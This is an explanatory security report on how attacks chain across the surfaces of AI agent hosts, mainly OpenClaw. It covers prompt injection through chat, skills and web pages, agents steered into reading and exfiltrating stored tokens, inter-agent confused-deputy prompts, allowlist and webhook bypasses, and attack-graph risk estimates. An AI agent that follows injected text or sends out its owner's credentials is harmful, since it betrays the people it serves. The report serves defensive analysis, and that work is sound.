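# Cross-surface attack chains against AI agent hosts: how an attack moves from one interface to another

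## What is an AI agent host, and when does an attack on it cross surfaces?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and other software carries them out, in a loop, until the model signals that the task is complete. The software around the model is the agent host, which runs the agent and connects the model to channels (messaging services, such as Telegram or Slack, where people message the agent), plugins, files, stored passwords and keys, and the network. For example, someone running a host on a home computer can message the agent from a train and have it search old mail, edit a document or run a command on that computer.

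An attacker can use those same connections. In a cross-surface attack chain, the attacker enters through one interface of the host and does the damage through another. For example, an attacker might send a chat message that, some steps later, causes the host to send out a stored access token in a web request. Multi-step attacks are not new, but agent hosts add a language model to the path. The model turns text into actions and cannot reliably distinguish text by its source.

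### OpenClaw and three contrasting designs

Most of the public evidence concerns one host, OpenClaw, a free and open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. The project was called Clawdbot for most of January 2026, became Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and took its current name a few days later, at the end of the month. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

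It spread very fast. In May 2026 it had about 366,000 stars on GitHub, where most open-source developers share code, and ranked sixth among all projects there, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). A star is a bookmark, so the count is a better measure of interest than of installations.

OpenClaw 2.0 (2026.8.1 in the project's own numbering) came out on 30 August 2026 with changes to installation, memory, skills, plugins and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). On 10 November 2026 the maintainers published stable version 2026.11.3, with 2026.11.5 already in beta, according to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), a feed that copies the project's announcements. A study from April or May 2026 therefore describes software that the maintainers have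 since changed many times.

Pirch and colleagues set three other hosts beside OpenClaw, each with a different idea of what to give up:

- IronClaw is a security-first reimplementation, with a core in the memory-safe language Rust and tools that run in sandboxes, restricted environments meant to keep the agent's actions away from the rest of the machine.
- Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of Python so that a person can actually read it.
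- NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, wraps an unmodified OpenClaw in a container and filters what goes in and out.

All three appeared between February and March 2026, and none of the four hosts withstood every attack that Pirch and colleagues tried.

### One request, from message to reply

Suppose a user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. Pirch and colleagues trace this request through the loop that such hosts share. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides OpenClaw into seven components, and the request can involve all of them. A useful question about each component is what it trusts, meaning what it acts on without further checking.

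When the message arrives in, say, Telegram, a channel adapter, the part of the host that handles that service, checks the sender against a list of permitted accounts, identifies the conversation the message belongs to, and puts the message in the gateway's queue. The adapter relies on the messaging platform to identify the sender.

The channel adapters, the agent, the process that runs commands and the operator's command line all connect to the gateway. It authenticates each connection, keeps messages for the same conversation in order and holds commands that await approval. It trusts whoever presents a valid token, password or paired device. *Security trust model*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, states that an authenticated caller is trusted across the whole gateway, and that commands to a machine paired with that gateway count as the operator's own.

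Next the host assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will see. The memory system contributes the conversation so far, long-term notes and some start-up files. The skills system contributes instructions from installed skills, which are extensions made up mainly of text for the model to read. Pirch and colleagues write the step as

pₛ = f(I, Mₑ, T, S, Cₑ)

where pₛ is the system prompt, the standing text that comes first. The function f builds it from the agent's identity I, the memories Mₑ that bear on the incoming event, the available tools T, the skill descriptions S and the state of the current session Cₑ. The user's message, pᵤ, goes in after it, and the pair [pₛ, pᵤ] starts a list that will grow. Trust is generous at this stage. The memory system relies on its own files, whoever's words ended up in them, and OpenClaw loads a skill with the standing of the operator,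 as Suwansathit and colleagues point out.

The agent runtime sends the list to the model provider, which may be an outside company or a model on local hardware. The host trusts the provider with everything in the context and also trusts the answer that comes back. For the weather request, the first answer is a structured request for a tool, such as "fetch the weather for this town". The runtime parses the request, runs the tool and appends the result to the list. It then sends the longer list back to the model, which returns a request for the tool that writes the spreadsheet. The runtime requires only that a tool call be well formed, and it has no way to determine whose instructions led to it.

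Some tools, such as web fetches and file reads, run inside the runtime. Others go back through the gateway to what Suwansathit and colleagues call local execution, a privileged process on the user's machine. This process compares the command's text with a list of permitted commands, checks whether someone has approved it, and runs it either in a sandbox or directly on the machine with full access to files. Apart from these checks, it trusts what the gateway sends. By default, OpenClaw lets commands run on the host machine without an approval prompt. Its maintainers describe this as a deliberate convenience for a single trusted operator, not a vulnerability in itself.

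When the model signals that it has finished, or the loop hits its step limit, the reply travels back through the gateway and the adapter to the chat, where the user reads that the spreadsheet is ready. The list behind that reply also contains the tool calls, their raw results and intermediate reasoning. Pirch and colleagues warn that this material can include sensitive data nobody meant to show, and that how much of it reaches the chat depends on the channel and on a verbosity setting.

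### Instructions, data and keys in one place

In the second pass through that loop, a single list contains the operator's rules, the user's request and the text of a weather page from somebody else's server. If the page contains a sentence addressed to the agent, the model may act on it.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker writes to the agent, and indirect when the text arrives inside content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Both work because a language model takes in one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence forces the model to treat some parts as instructions and others only as data.

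Ordinary computers once had a similar weakness. Programs and data share the same memory, so an attacker who could write data could sometimes get the machine to run it. Operating systems addressed this with data execution prevention, which marks a region of memory as either writable or executable and relies on the hardware to enforce the restriction. Pirch and colleagues use this comparison to show that a model's context has no widely adopted equivalent. Hosts do include warnings about injection in the system prompt, but those warnings are also text, and later text can lead the model to ignore them.

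Pirch and colleagues go further and judge that models that reliably resist manipulation are out of reach for the foreseeable future. They infer this from the volume of attacks in the literature, which is evidence but not proof, and a model that resists more often is still worth having. But OpenClaw's maintainers also assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, so they say to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to rely on the model last.

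This matters more because the agent has credentials worth stealing. A credential is a password, key or token that proves a right of access, and many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A host needs a key to pay for the model, a token for each chat service, and logins for the mail, calendar and other accounts in which it works. It has to store these because its owner wants it to act while they are away or asleep and can't enter a password.

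An agent host tends to store its credentials close to what the model can reach. In many OpenClaw-style hosts, according to Pirch and colleagues, the model, tools, memory and file access share one application-level trust domain. A tool that can open the user's documents can therefore often open the file with the keys too. Programs that the host starts can also inherit secrets through environment variables, which are settings passed from one program to the next. OpenClaw's maintainers were still working on this separation in November 2026. Releasebot lists a fix in version 2026.11.3 that stops helper programs, including the one for the messaging service Signal, from inheriting gateway secrets they don't need. NemoClaw goes further and keeps credentials out of any place that the agent can read directly.

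### From a single surface to a chain

A surface is any interface through which outside input reaches the host or through which the host acts on the outside. Examples include chat channels, the gateway's network port, the marketplace that supplies skills, the web pages the agent fetches and the commands it runs. Suwansathit and colleagues list ten attack surfaces for OpenClaw, and over half of the 470 security advisories they studied concern two of them, the gateway and the channels. Their list is broader than the definition above because it includes parts such as the engine that controls which commands may run. That engine is inside the host and is better thought of as a guard on a trust boundary.

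A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Pirch and colleagues describe a generic host with three trust boundaries. The first is between the host and the outside network, and the gateway guards it. The second separates the host's core from what the model can access directly, such as session logs and tools. The third separates the core from the file system and the underlying machine.

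A boundary protects a host only as well as the check that enforces it. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, describes a check that was incomplete. OpenClaw gave the agent a tool for changing the gateway's settings and protected the sensitive ones with a list of forbidden entries, which developers maintained by hand. As the number of settings grew, the list fell behind. A model that had access to the tool and was under an attacker's influence could therefore make lasting changes to how the host ran commands or forwarded credentials. A list of permitted settings would have been safer, because each new setting would be blocked until someone added it to the list.

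The two attacks compared here begin with the same kind of message. In the first, someone writes to a team's agent and gets it to announce falsely that a meeting has moved to four o'clock. The attack enters through the chat and does its harm there. People may miss the meeting, but the attacker gains nothing they can use in a further attack, and the trouble ends when a colleague corrects the time.

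In the second, the message makes the agent read a stored token and send it out. This is a cross-surface chain, a sequence of links in which the attacker enters at one surface and reaches the goal through another. Each link has a precondition and a yield, and each link's yield is the precondition for the next. Egress, in the last row below, is any path data can take out of the host, including web requests and the agent's own messages.

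| Link | What the attacker must already have | What the link yields |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the message | An account whose messages the host accepts | The attacker's text in the model's context |
| Steer the model | Text in the context that the model will follow | A tool call of the attacker's choosing |
| Read the token | That tool call, and a tool able to open the file with the token | The token in the context |
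| Send the token out | The token in the context, and an open egress path | A copy of the token in the attacker's hands |

If the stolen credential is a bearer token, the attacker can use it from any computer and no longer needs the host. Correcting a message in the chat no longer helps, so the owner has to learn of the theft and revoke the token.

In a borderline case, the agent pastes the token into its reply in the same chat, so the attack enters and exits through the same surface. It still makes sense to count this as a chain, because the attacker needed access to the file, not just conversation, to get the token.

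Suwansathit and colleagues sort such links into six stages: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation (gaining more rights than one started with) and impact. They took five of these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and added context manipulation because they found no counterpart there. An attacker at the context manipulation stage has only changed what the model treats as its task, without breaking a password check or running any code.

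The counting method also affects what a project will fix. OpenClaw's maintainers close reports as requiring no action when the chain consists of prompt injection alone and bypasses no policy, login or sandbox. This is a defensible rule for sorting bug reports, since no patch to the host will stop a model from being misled by text it reads. But under permissive settings, the host could allow every action in the table's chain, and the owner would lose the token without the project counting it as a vulnerability.

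### Where the attacker starts

The first step in an attack chain depends on who the attacker is. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who has no direct access to the machine but knows the host's source code, default file locations and tool names. Assuming this knowledge is only realistic for open-source software. Such an attacker could still start from several quite different positions.

A stranger on a channel has the least access. They know the agent's account name and can send it a message. According to OpenClaw's README, an unknown sender must by default go through pairing and get the operator's approval before the agent responds to a private message. A stranger therefore needs a flaw in the sender check, or an operator who has opened the agent to everyone.

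An accepted chat peer, such as a colleague in a shared workspace or a thief with that colleague's phone, has already passed that check. In OpenClaw's model, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can also read the other conversations on the same gateway, including those of other users. The maintainers say that people who do not trust each other should use separate gateways. OpenClaw's design therefore does not guarantee protection against a hostile peer, though such peers do occur in offices.

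A plugin publisher can reach an agent without interacting with it, by uploading a skill to a marketplace and waiting for someone to install it. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offered over a million skills by May 2026. The publisher is in a strong position because the skill's text enters the context as trusted instruction and the package may include its own programs. However, a skill that relies entirely on the model is less predictable for its author, because it only describes how to reach a goal and the model selects which tools to call at run time.

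An attacker who writes a page or document that the agent reads can attack without having an account or installing anything. The attacker only has to put text where an agent will find it, and a user's harmless request then leads the agent to read it, as with the weather page. The attacker can't control when this happens and often doesn't know which tools the agent has.

The last surface is a website open in the user's browser, and the first link in an attack from there may not involve the model. The browser runs on the user's side of the network, so it can often reach a gateway that outsiders cannot, and a hostile page can make it open a connection there. The gateway therefore has to check which site a connection comes from. *openclaw 2026.3.11* (2026) describes a flaw in this check that OpenClaw's maintainers fixed in March 2026. When the gateway sat behind a trusted proxy (an intermediate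 server that vouches for its users), an untrusted site could gain administrator rights over it. The fix makes the gateway check the origin of every browser connection, with or without a proxy.

Pirch and colleagues excluded attacks on the web management interface and assumed that pairing works, so their tests cover attacks from peers, skills and the content an agent reads. Evidence about attacks from strangers and hostile browser tabs has to come from advisories and from demonstrations against particular versions.

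## Why can several moderate weaknesses add up to a full compromise?

Each weakness looks moderate because it gives an attacker only part of what a full compromise requires. Getting a sentence into a model's context does not by itself open a file, and a readable token file is useless to an attacker who cannot reach the host. In the early 2000s, researchers studying corporate networks developed a way to reason about how such weaknesses combine, and it applies to agent hosts with few changes.

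### Links, paths and cuts

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, treats every step of an attack as a rule with preconditions and effects. In its example, the attacker uses an old Unix program for copying files between machines. The attacker needs a machine that has the program, a command line on that machine, a network connection to the victim, and a victim that trusts that machine. When all four conditions hold, the attacker can put any file on the victim, including programs for the next step.

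In symbols, let C be the set of conditions that hold at some moment, pre(a) the conditions that link a needs, and eff(a) the conditions it adds. The attacker can use link a only if

pre(a) ⊆ C

and afterwards the conditions are C ∪ eff(a). An attack is a sequence of links in which each link is usable when its turn comes and the last one adds the attacker's goal. If we draw each set of conditions as a point and each link as an arrow, every attack is a path through the resulting attack graph. The preconditions of a link must all hold together. Where either of two conditions would do, the graph has two arrows.

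The rule only adds conditions, so the attacker never loses what an earlier step gained. Ammann and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity, and it greatly reduces the work of analysis. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing listed every state of a small network and got a graph of 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges from just eight kinds of attack. Ammann and colleagues calculate that their own method would need at most 229 nodes for a problem of that size.

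The assumption that an attacker's gains are permanent is somewhat pessimistic for an agent host. The attacker's text can drop out of the context when a session ends, and the owner can revoke a token. Ammann and colleagues also leave out the case where someone catches the attacker midway. A defender who plans around the assumption is being cautious, but a forecast of how often attacks succeed has to allow for these setbacks.

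A defence takes links away. Jha and colleagues call a set of links critical if every path to the goal uses at least one of them, so that removing the set leaves the attacker no path at all. If R is the collection of all sets of links that reach the goal, then K is critical when

K ∩ A ≠ ∅ for every A in R.

*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) describes a workstation user who wants full control of a database server and has three paths to it. The first exploits the secure login service on a neighbouring file server, the second goes through that file server's file-transfer and remote-command services, and the third leads straight to the database server. Blocking login and remote-command traffic to the file server closes the first two paths but not the third. All three end by exploiting the same memory error on the database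 server, so fixing that error alone would deny the attacker full control, though the attacker could still gain an ordinary user's access.

Checking whether a proposed set of fixes cuts every path is quick. Finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in all cases, so Jha and colleagues offer a shortcut that repeatedly removes the link shared by the most remaining attacks. For one agent host with a dozen links, a person can find the smallest set by hand. A link missing from the graph is a more serious problem, because fixes that cut every path in the graph may still leave open an attack that uses the missing link.

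A fix that leaves some path open can still be worth making. In a smaller network that Jha and colleagues analysed, fixing the flaw in the login service did not stop the intruder, but every remaining path triggered an alarm.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) draws the same kind of graph for AI agents. Each arrow is labeled with the attacker's technique and its precondition, and the graph marks where a filter or check could block the technique.

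### The agent as a confused deputy

One link in an agent's graph is unusual because it lets the attacker use a right without acquiring it. The link depends on what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that has authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Suppose a printing service has permission to write to any folder and lets its users choose where to save a log. A user without permission to open the payroll file can name that file as the log's location, and the service will overwrite it, because it checks only its own permission to write there and not the user's.

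*AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) applies the idea to agents. An intruder usually moves through a company by stealing a password or token and presenting it to the next system. With an agent, the intruder can skip the theft because the agent is already logged in to the mail, the code repository and the cloud account. Schneider, a consultant who sells security assessments of agents, considers this a third class of movement between systems, alongside network access and stolen identity. The classification matters less than the effect on the graph, which is that the precondition "holds a valid credential" disappears from every link that the agent carries out itself.

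Suwansathit and colleagues describe a clear case of this in OpenClaw, where one agent session could send a prompt to another. Model providers accept only alternating user and assistant turns, so the host stored the incoming prompt as a user turn, and the receiving model had no sign that another agent had written it. An attacker who influenced the first session could therefore give instructions in the second without having any rights there. The maintainers' fix records each prompt's origin and adds a short note before the prompt in the context. Other parts of the host can enforce rules based on the recorded origin, but the note is weaker protection, for the same reason that the warnings in the system prompt are.

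### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Many useful agents have all three, often because their owner connected tools from different suppliers, even though no single tool was dangerous alone.

Stealing data through prompt injection requires untrusted content to steer the model, access to private data to read the token, and outside communication to send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison reports that vendors who fixed such flaws usually did so by blocking the route for sending data out. The model remained as easy to mislead as before, but the attacker no longer received any data.

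He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once, and he distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of injections. He argues that 95% is a failing grade in web security because attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways and need only one that works.

The test covers only data theft, so it misses an attacker who wants the agent to delete files and doesn't need to send anything out. It also misses a hostile browser tab that connects directly to the gateway, because that attack doesn't need the model. The third capability, outside communication, is broader than it sounds. Willison counts any web request, loading an image, and even offering the user a link to click, so an agent may still be able to communicate externally after its owner removes the email tool.

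### An invented example with numbers

The figures here are invented and describe no real host. Suppose an attacker's message reaches the model. The model follows it with probability 0.5, the agent can read the token with probability 0.8, and some egress path is open with probability 0.9. If the three are independent, so that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

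p = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

A single attempt fails almost two times in three, but the attacker can easily send more messages. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.36 and five attempts, that is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 0.89.

Suppose the owner now restricts outgoing traffic so that egress is open with probability 0.05. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.02, and at least one of five succeeds with probability of about 0.10. Reducing any other probability in the chain by the same proportion would have the same effect, but an owner can change network rules today and has much less control over how often a model follows hostile text.

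Independence usually fails, though. A model's response varies from one attempt to the next, but file permissions and network rules stay the same until somebody changes them. So suppose that 0.8 and 0.9 are shares of hosts: the token is readable on 80% of them and egress is open on 90%. Five attempts on one host then give the attacker five chances with the model but only one with the settings:

0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.70.

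However long the attacker continues, the result cannot exceed 0.72, because the remaining hosts have no working path.

| Invented case | One attempt | Five independent attempts | Five attempts, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Model follows the text half as often (0.25) | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Egress open with probability 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

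The simple formula overstates the danger in this case, but it can also understate it. Suppose two safeguards each fail on one host in ten. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on one host in a hundred. If the same careless installation causes both failures, both safeguards fail on one host in ten. Attackers also learn from a failed attempt and rephrase, which raises their chances next time, but a failed attempt that alerts the owner lowers them.

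Nobody has good figures for most of these links. Jha and colleagues, whose example used imaginary probabilities, let the analyst leave some probabilities blank and assume that the attacker gets the best available outcome at those points. If we leave the model's figure blank, the invented chain comes out at 0.72, the same as for an attacker with unlimited attempts. That seems the right way to treat prompt injection when planning, at least until someone can measure its success rate against attackers who adapt.

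### A second way to the same token

Suppose the invented host has another entry point. With probability 0.3, the owner installs a hostile skill that includes a program, which reads the same token file and sends the token out by the same route. The program needs no cooperation from the model.

If the attacker tries each entry once, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, and the attacker gets the token with probability 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.47. If the owner closes the chat entry, an attack through the skill still succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.22. If the owner leaves both entries open but cuts the chance of successful egress to 0.05, the attack succeeds with probability of about 0.03.

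In the graph, the two entries together form a critical set, but only until a third entry appears. Reading the token and sending it out are each critical alone because both paths use them, but this holds only if the paths really share those steps. For example, a traffic rule that covers the agent's web tool but not the programs that a skill starts would block one way out and leave the other open, and the owner might not notice until the token had been stolen.

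### What 470 advisories show

Suwansathit and colleagues studied where the links in attack chains occur in one host, OpenClaw, using 470 of its security advisories, which are notices that describe a flaw and usually its fix. Researchers filed these between 31 January and 15 April 2026 in three waves: 73 in a coordinated audit up to 16 February, 150 in the rest of that month, and 247 from March to mid-April. Suwansathit and colleagues grouped the advisories by surface and examined the code changes behind selected fixes to find the causes. They also drew up a matrix of ten surfaces by six attack stages and marked each cell where they judged that an attacker could exploit that surface at that stage.

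| Surface | Advisories, February | Advisories, April | Stages marked in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | Execution, credential access, privilege escalation |
| Channels | 35 | 119 | Initial access, context manipulation |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | Privilege escalation, impact |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | Execution, privilege escalation, impact |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | Privilege escalation, impact |
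| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | Initial access, context manipulation, impact |
| Context window | 5 | 11 | Context manipulation, execution |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | Impact |
| Model provider | 0 | 2 | Context manipulation, execution |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 | All six |
| Total | 190 | 470 | |

Tool dispatch is where the host turns the model's requests into actions, and the container boundary is the wall of the sandbox. The gateway also ranks highest in severity, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories.

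The matrix supports the idea that serious attacks on a host tend to cross surfaces. The marks for channels stop at context manipulation, so an attacker who starts in a chat must move to another surface to do damage. But the marks are judgements about what is possible, and the only row with all six is based on a single advisory. At least one mark also seems to be missing, because the matrix shows credential access only at the gateway and between agents, yet an agent that opens a token file with an ordinary file tool obtains a credential through tool dispatch. The matrix also doesn't record what an attacker must gain from a flaw at one stage to exploit the next, so it can't show which of the possible links actually connect.

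The counts also need some care. Suwansathit and colleagues do not explain how they assigned advisories to surfaces or whether a second person checked the assignments, which matters when one flaw affects both the gateway and a tool. Their detailed chapters still use the February figures, with 35 advisories for channels, 40 for the gateway and 7 for plugins. The 280 later advisories therefore appear mainly as totals, and the explanations of root causes come from the earlier, smaller set.

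### Do chains survive local fixes?

The study's main thesis is that OpenClaw makes trust decisions separately in each layer, and often at each place in the code, so chains across layers resist fixes in one layer. Taken literally, the claim about fixes conflicts with the graph model, because a chain needs all its links and a sound fix to any one of them breaks it.

Suwansathit and colleagues work through only one full chain, in which three gateway flaws lead from a tool call to commands on the host. This chain fits the graph model better than it fits the thesis. The maintainers fixed each flaw where it occurred, and the study doesn't describe a version of the chain that still worked after one of those fixes. It does show that no single check covered the whole path, which explains how the chain arose but doesn't establish that local repair fails.

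The evidence better supports a weaker form of the thesis. Between 22 and 24 February 2026, the maintainers patched three bypasses of the command policy in separate changes. All three came from the assumption that the host can tell what a command will do by reading its text. An attacker whose chain needed a forbidden command could have switched between these bypasses, so patching one would have left two. The sender checks in the chat channels have the same problem on a larger scale. Developers independently made the same mistake in different adapters, which resulted in 13 advisories.

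An attack chain can still work after one flaw is patched if another flaw gives the attacker the same capability. Defenders therefore need to group flaws by the capability they give an attacker and, after each patch, check whether another flaw still provides it.

Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single policy check with access to both the origin of a request and the action requested, whichever layers the request passes through. If every path went through that check, it alone would be a critical set. They did not build or test it, and a mistake in it would expose everything behind it. Some paths would also bypass it, for instance when a skill's text leads the user to run a program by hand.

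### What severity scores and advisory counts miss

Most advisories carry a severity rating, and the industry standard for these ratings is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score reflects how an attacker reaches a flaw, how hard the flaw is to exploit, and how much it directly harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Singhal and Ou objected in 2011 that such scores measure each flaw in isolation, and that counting flaws does not measure a network's security either.

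In the invented chain, the message that misleads the model might earn a moderate score, if the project accepts it as a flaw. The readable token file is a permission that somebody granted, and open egress is a feature. No advisory exists for either, so no one scores them, yet the token still leaves the host. Dehghantanha distinguishes enablers, such as higher privileges or a lasting foothold, from outcomes, such as stolen data and fraud. The harm from an enabler depends on what the attacker can do next, so a score for direct harm suits outcomes much better.

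CVSS has since reached version 4.0, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a scoring system that adds factors for AI agents to it. According to Schneider, these include autonomy, tool use and interaction with other agents. The factors are useful for describing how far an agent could amplify a flaw, but they do not identify the other weaknesses on the same path. Singhal and Ou would keep the scores for single flaws and use them as inputs to a calculation over the whole graph. This takes more work because somebody has to draw the graph for each installation.

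Counts by surface also reflect where researchers looked. In February the command policy had the most advisories of any surface, but by mid-April it was third, behind the gateway and the channels. The code changed during those weeks, but so did the number and interests of the people searching it. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute low counts to novelty rather than an absence of risk, but they don't apply the same reasoning to high counts, and they call the gateway the single highest-risk surface. It may well be, given how much passes through it, but the count alone can't establish that.

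Research on agents in general is uneven in a similar way. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and published materials such as code or data. Those tests concentrated on prompts, memory and tools, mostly with a single agent. They less often covered groups of agents or attacks that persist over time. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes the studies they selected, not the whole field. Because the review covers academic papers, it supports the point about OpenClaw's advisories only indirectly.

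The context window is probably the most undercounted surface. It has 11 of the 470 advisories, although almost any attack that steers the model passes through it. Under the maintainers' rule on reports that show only prompt injection, many successful injections would never become advisories.

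## How does an attacker reach the agent through chat, plugins or web pages?

An attacker can get the model to follow text they wrote, or get past the host's own checks without involving the model. In the first case, the host delivers the text as its developers intended. In the second, the host's code misidentifies who sent a message or opened a connection. A patch can correct the code, and the host can also limit whose text reaches the model.

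The next steps in the chain depend on the kind of access the attacker has gained. In a conversation, the host treats the attacker's messages as coming from a permitted user, and the attacker can usually read the replies and try again. An attacker who has influence over the model has text in its context but often sees no reply. An authenticated session gives the attacker a logged-in connection to the gateway, which can be used to send commands that bypass the model.

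### Allowlists that trusted a name

OpenClaw's chat adapters check each sender against an allowlist, the operator's list of accounts that may talk to the agent. Chat platforms give every account a permanent identifier, and most also show a name that the account's owner can change. How secure the list is depends on which of the two the adapter checks.

Nextcloud Talk, the chat service of a self-hosted office suite, sends both with each message. OpenClaw's adapter accepted a sender with identifier i and display name n if

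i ∈ L or n ∈ L,

where L is the allowlist. The attacker chooses n. If the operator had listed the identifier "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and pass, with no special rights on the server. The operator had made no mistake here, since the list contained the correct permanent identifier.

The fix deletes the second condition. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that this only required removing code, and that the compiler now reports an error wherever other code still relies on matching by name. According to OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026), the flaw affected an optional, separately installed plugin and was fixed in version 2026.2.6.

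Telegram gives each account a permanent number and lets its owner add a username. If the owner later gives up the username, somebody else can claim it. An operator who had listed a friend's username as allowed would then admit the new holder. The attacker has less control than on Nextcloud because the username must first become free. This may explain why OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) lists a severity of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for Nextcloud.

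One of OpenClaw's tests used to check that a listed username let a message through. The maintainers kept the test and reversed the expected result. Since version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw has accepted only numeric IDs for Telegram. It also warns about usernames left in old configurations, and a repair command tries to replace them with numeric IDs.

The repair command looks up which Telegram account currently holds each username. If a username now belongs to someone else, the command could add that person's numeric ID to the list, so an operator should check the results against the people they meant to admit.

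### Why the same error came back

Thirteen of the early advisories record this mistake, on platforms including Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. Suwansathit and colleagues trace it to developers each building adapters from one platform's documentation, with no shared code for identifying senders. Developers kept choosing readable names because they are the obvious choice for a list that people edit by hand, although every affected platform documents which field is permanent.

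This comparison can go wrong in several ways. A Matrix address combines a username with the name of the server hosting the account. *CVE-2026-28471*, from the security company AISLE, describes an adapter that could match the username and ignore the server, so a user with the same name on another server could pass. The Discord adapter simplified names before comparing them, so two different names could become identical, according to Vulners' *OpenClaw has a Discord `allowFrom` slug-collision authorization bypass*. The most severe flaw AISLE found in OpenClaw was in the voice-call extension, where the list check compared suffixes.

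Fixes also tended to cover only the reported field. After the maintainers stopped accepting Nextcloud Talk senders by display name, GitLab's *GHSA-5f7h-p83x-5vc2* (2026) reported in April that the adapter still identified permitted rooms by name, so another room with the same name could match. GitLab later withdrew the entry as a duplicate of another advisory.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity function would have prevented all thirteen bypasses, and that a reviewer would have to audit it only once. That is plausible for checks made when a message arrives, but five further flaws, made public in June and July 2026, occurred earlier in the process.

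VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* explains how the flaws worked. The adapters could check a permanent identifier for each message, but they converted the names in the allowlist to identifiers when the host started up. An attacker who took a permitted person's display name before the next restart could therefore get their own identifier onto the list. They could then change the name back and keep their access, because the host was now checking messages against the attacker's identifier instead of the permitted person's.

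The OSV database has a record for each platform: *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) for Matrix, *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) for Discord, *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) for Zalo, *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) for Slack and *CVE-2026-62224* (2026) for Microsoft Teams.

| Platform | Record published | First fixed version | Severity (CVSS 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 11 June | 2026.5.7 | 7.7 |
| Discord | 16 June | 2026.5.7 | 8.6 |
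| Zalo | 16 June | 2026.5.3 | 8.6 |
| Slack | 2 July | 2026.5.3 | 8.6 |
| Microsoft Teams | 17 July | 2026.5.12 | 2.3 |

The fixed versions have version numbers dated May, so operators who updated promptly were probably safe before the records appeared. The Teams score is low mainly because whoever assigned it expected little harm to confidentiality or integrity, while the Discord score is based on a lot of harm to both. Either score could be right for a particular host, depending on what its agent can do.

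An earlier change to OpenClaw's code, *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*, tried to make every channel match allowlist entries by ID unless the operator turned on a setting labelled dangerous. But according to the documentation in the same change, the host still translated allowlist names into IDs at startup. A shared identity function would have to cover that translation too, or refuse names altogether.

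The people who found the five flaws used agentgg, a tool that turns past advisories into search patterns. VPNCentral reports that one pattern, built from the earlier allowlist mistake, matched all five adapters. Maintainers could run the same kind of search after each fix, which seems a low-effort way to find the remaining copies of a mistake.

An impostor who passes the allowlist can converse with the agent. The host treats their requests as a permitted user's, so they may be able to ask for a file without needing an injection. If the agent refuses, they can see the refusal and rephrase the request.

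### Messages that never came from the platform

Some platforms deliver messages through a webhook, a web address on the operator's side to which the platform sends a request for each new message. Anyone who learns the address can send requests there too. The platform therefore signs its requests. In the scheme that Suwansathit and colleagues recommend, the sender computes

s = HMAC(k, m)

from the message m and a secret key k that it shares with the host. The host repeats the calculation and accepts the request only if it gets the same s. Without k, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for a message of their own.

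Ten advisories concern adapters that omitted this check or made exceptions to it. The adapter for the phone service Telnyx lacked it, and the Telegram adapter skipped it where it should not have. The adapter for Twilio, another phone service, exempted requests that appeared to come from the same machine. GitLab links this exemption to a compatibility option for ngrok, a service that relays internet requests to a program on a private computer. Because such a relay can deliver requests through a program on the host's own machine, a stranger's request can look local.

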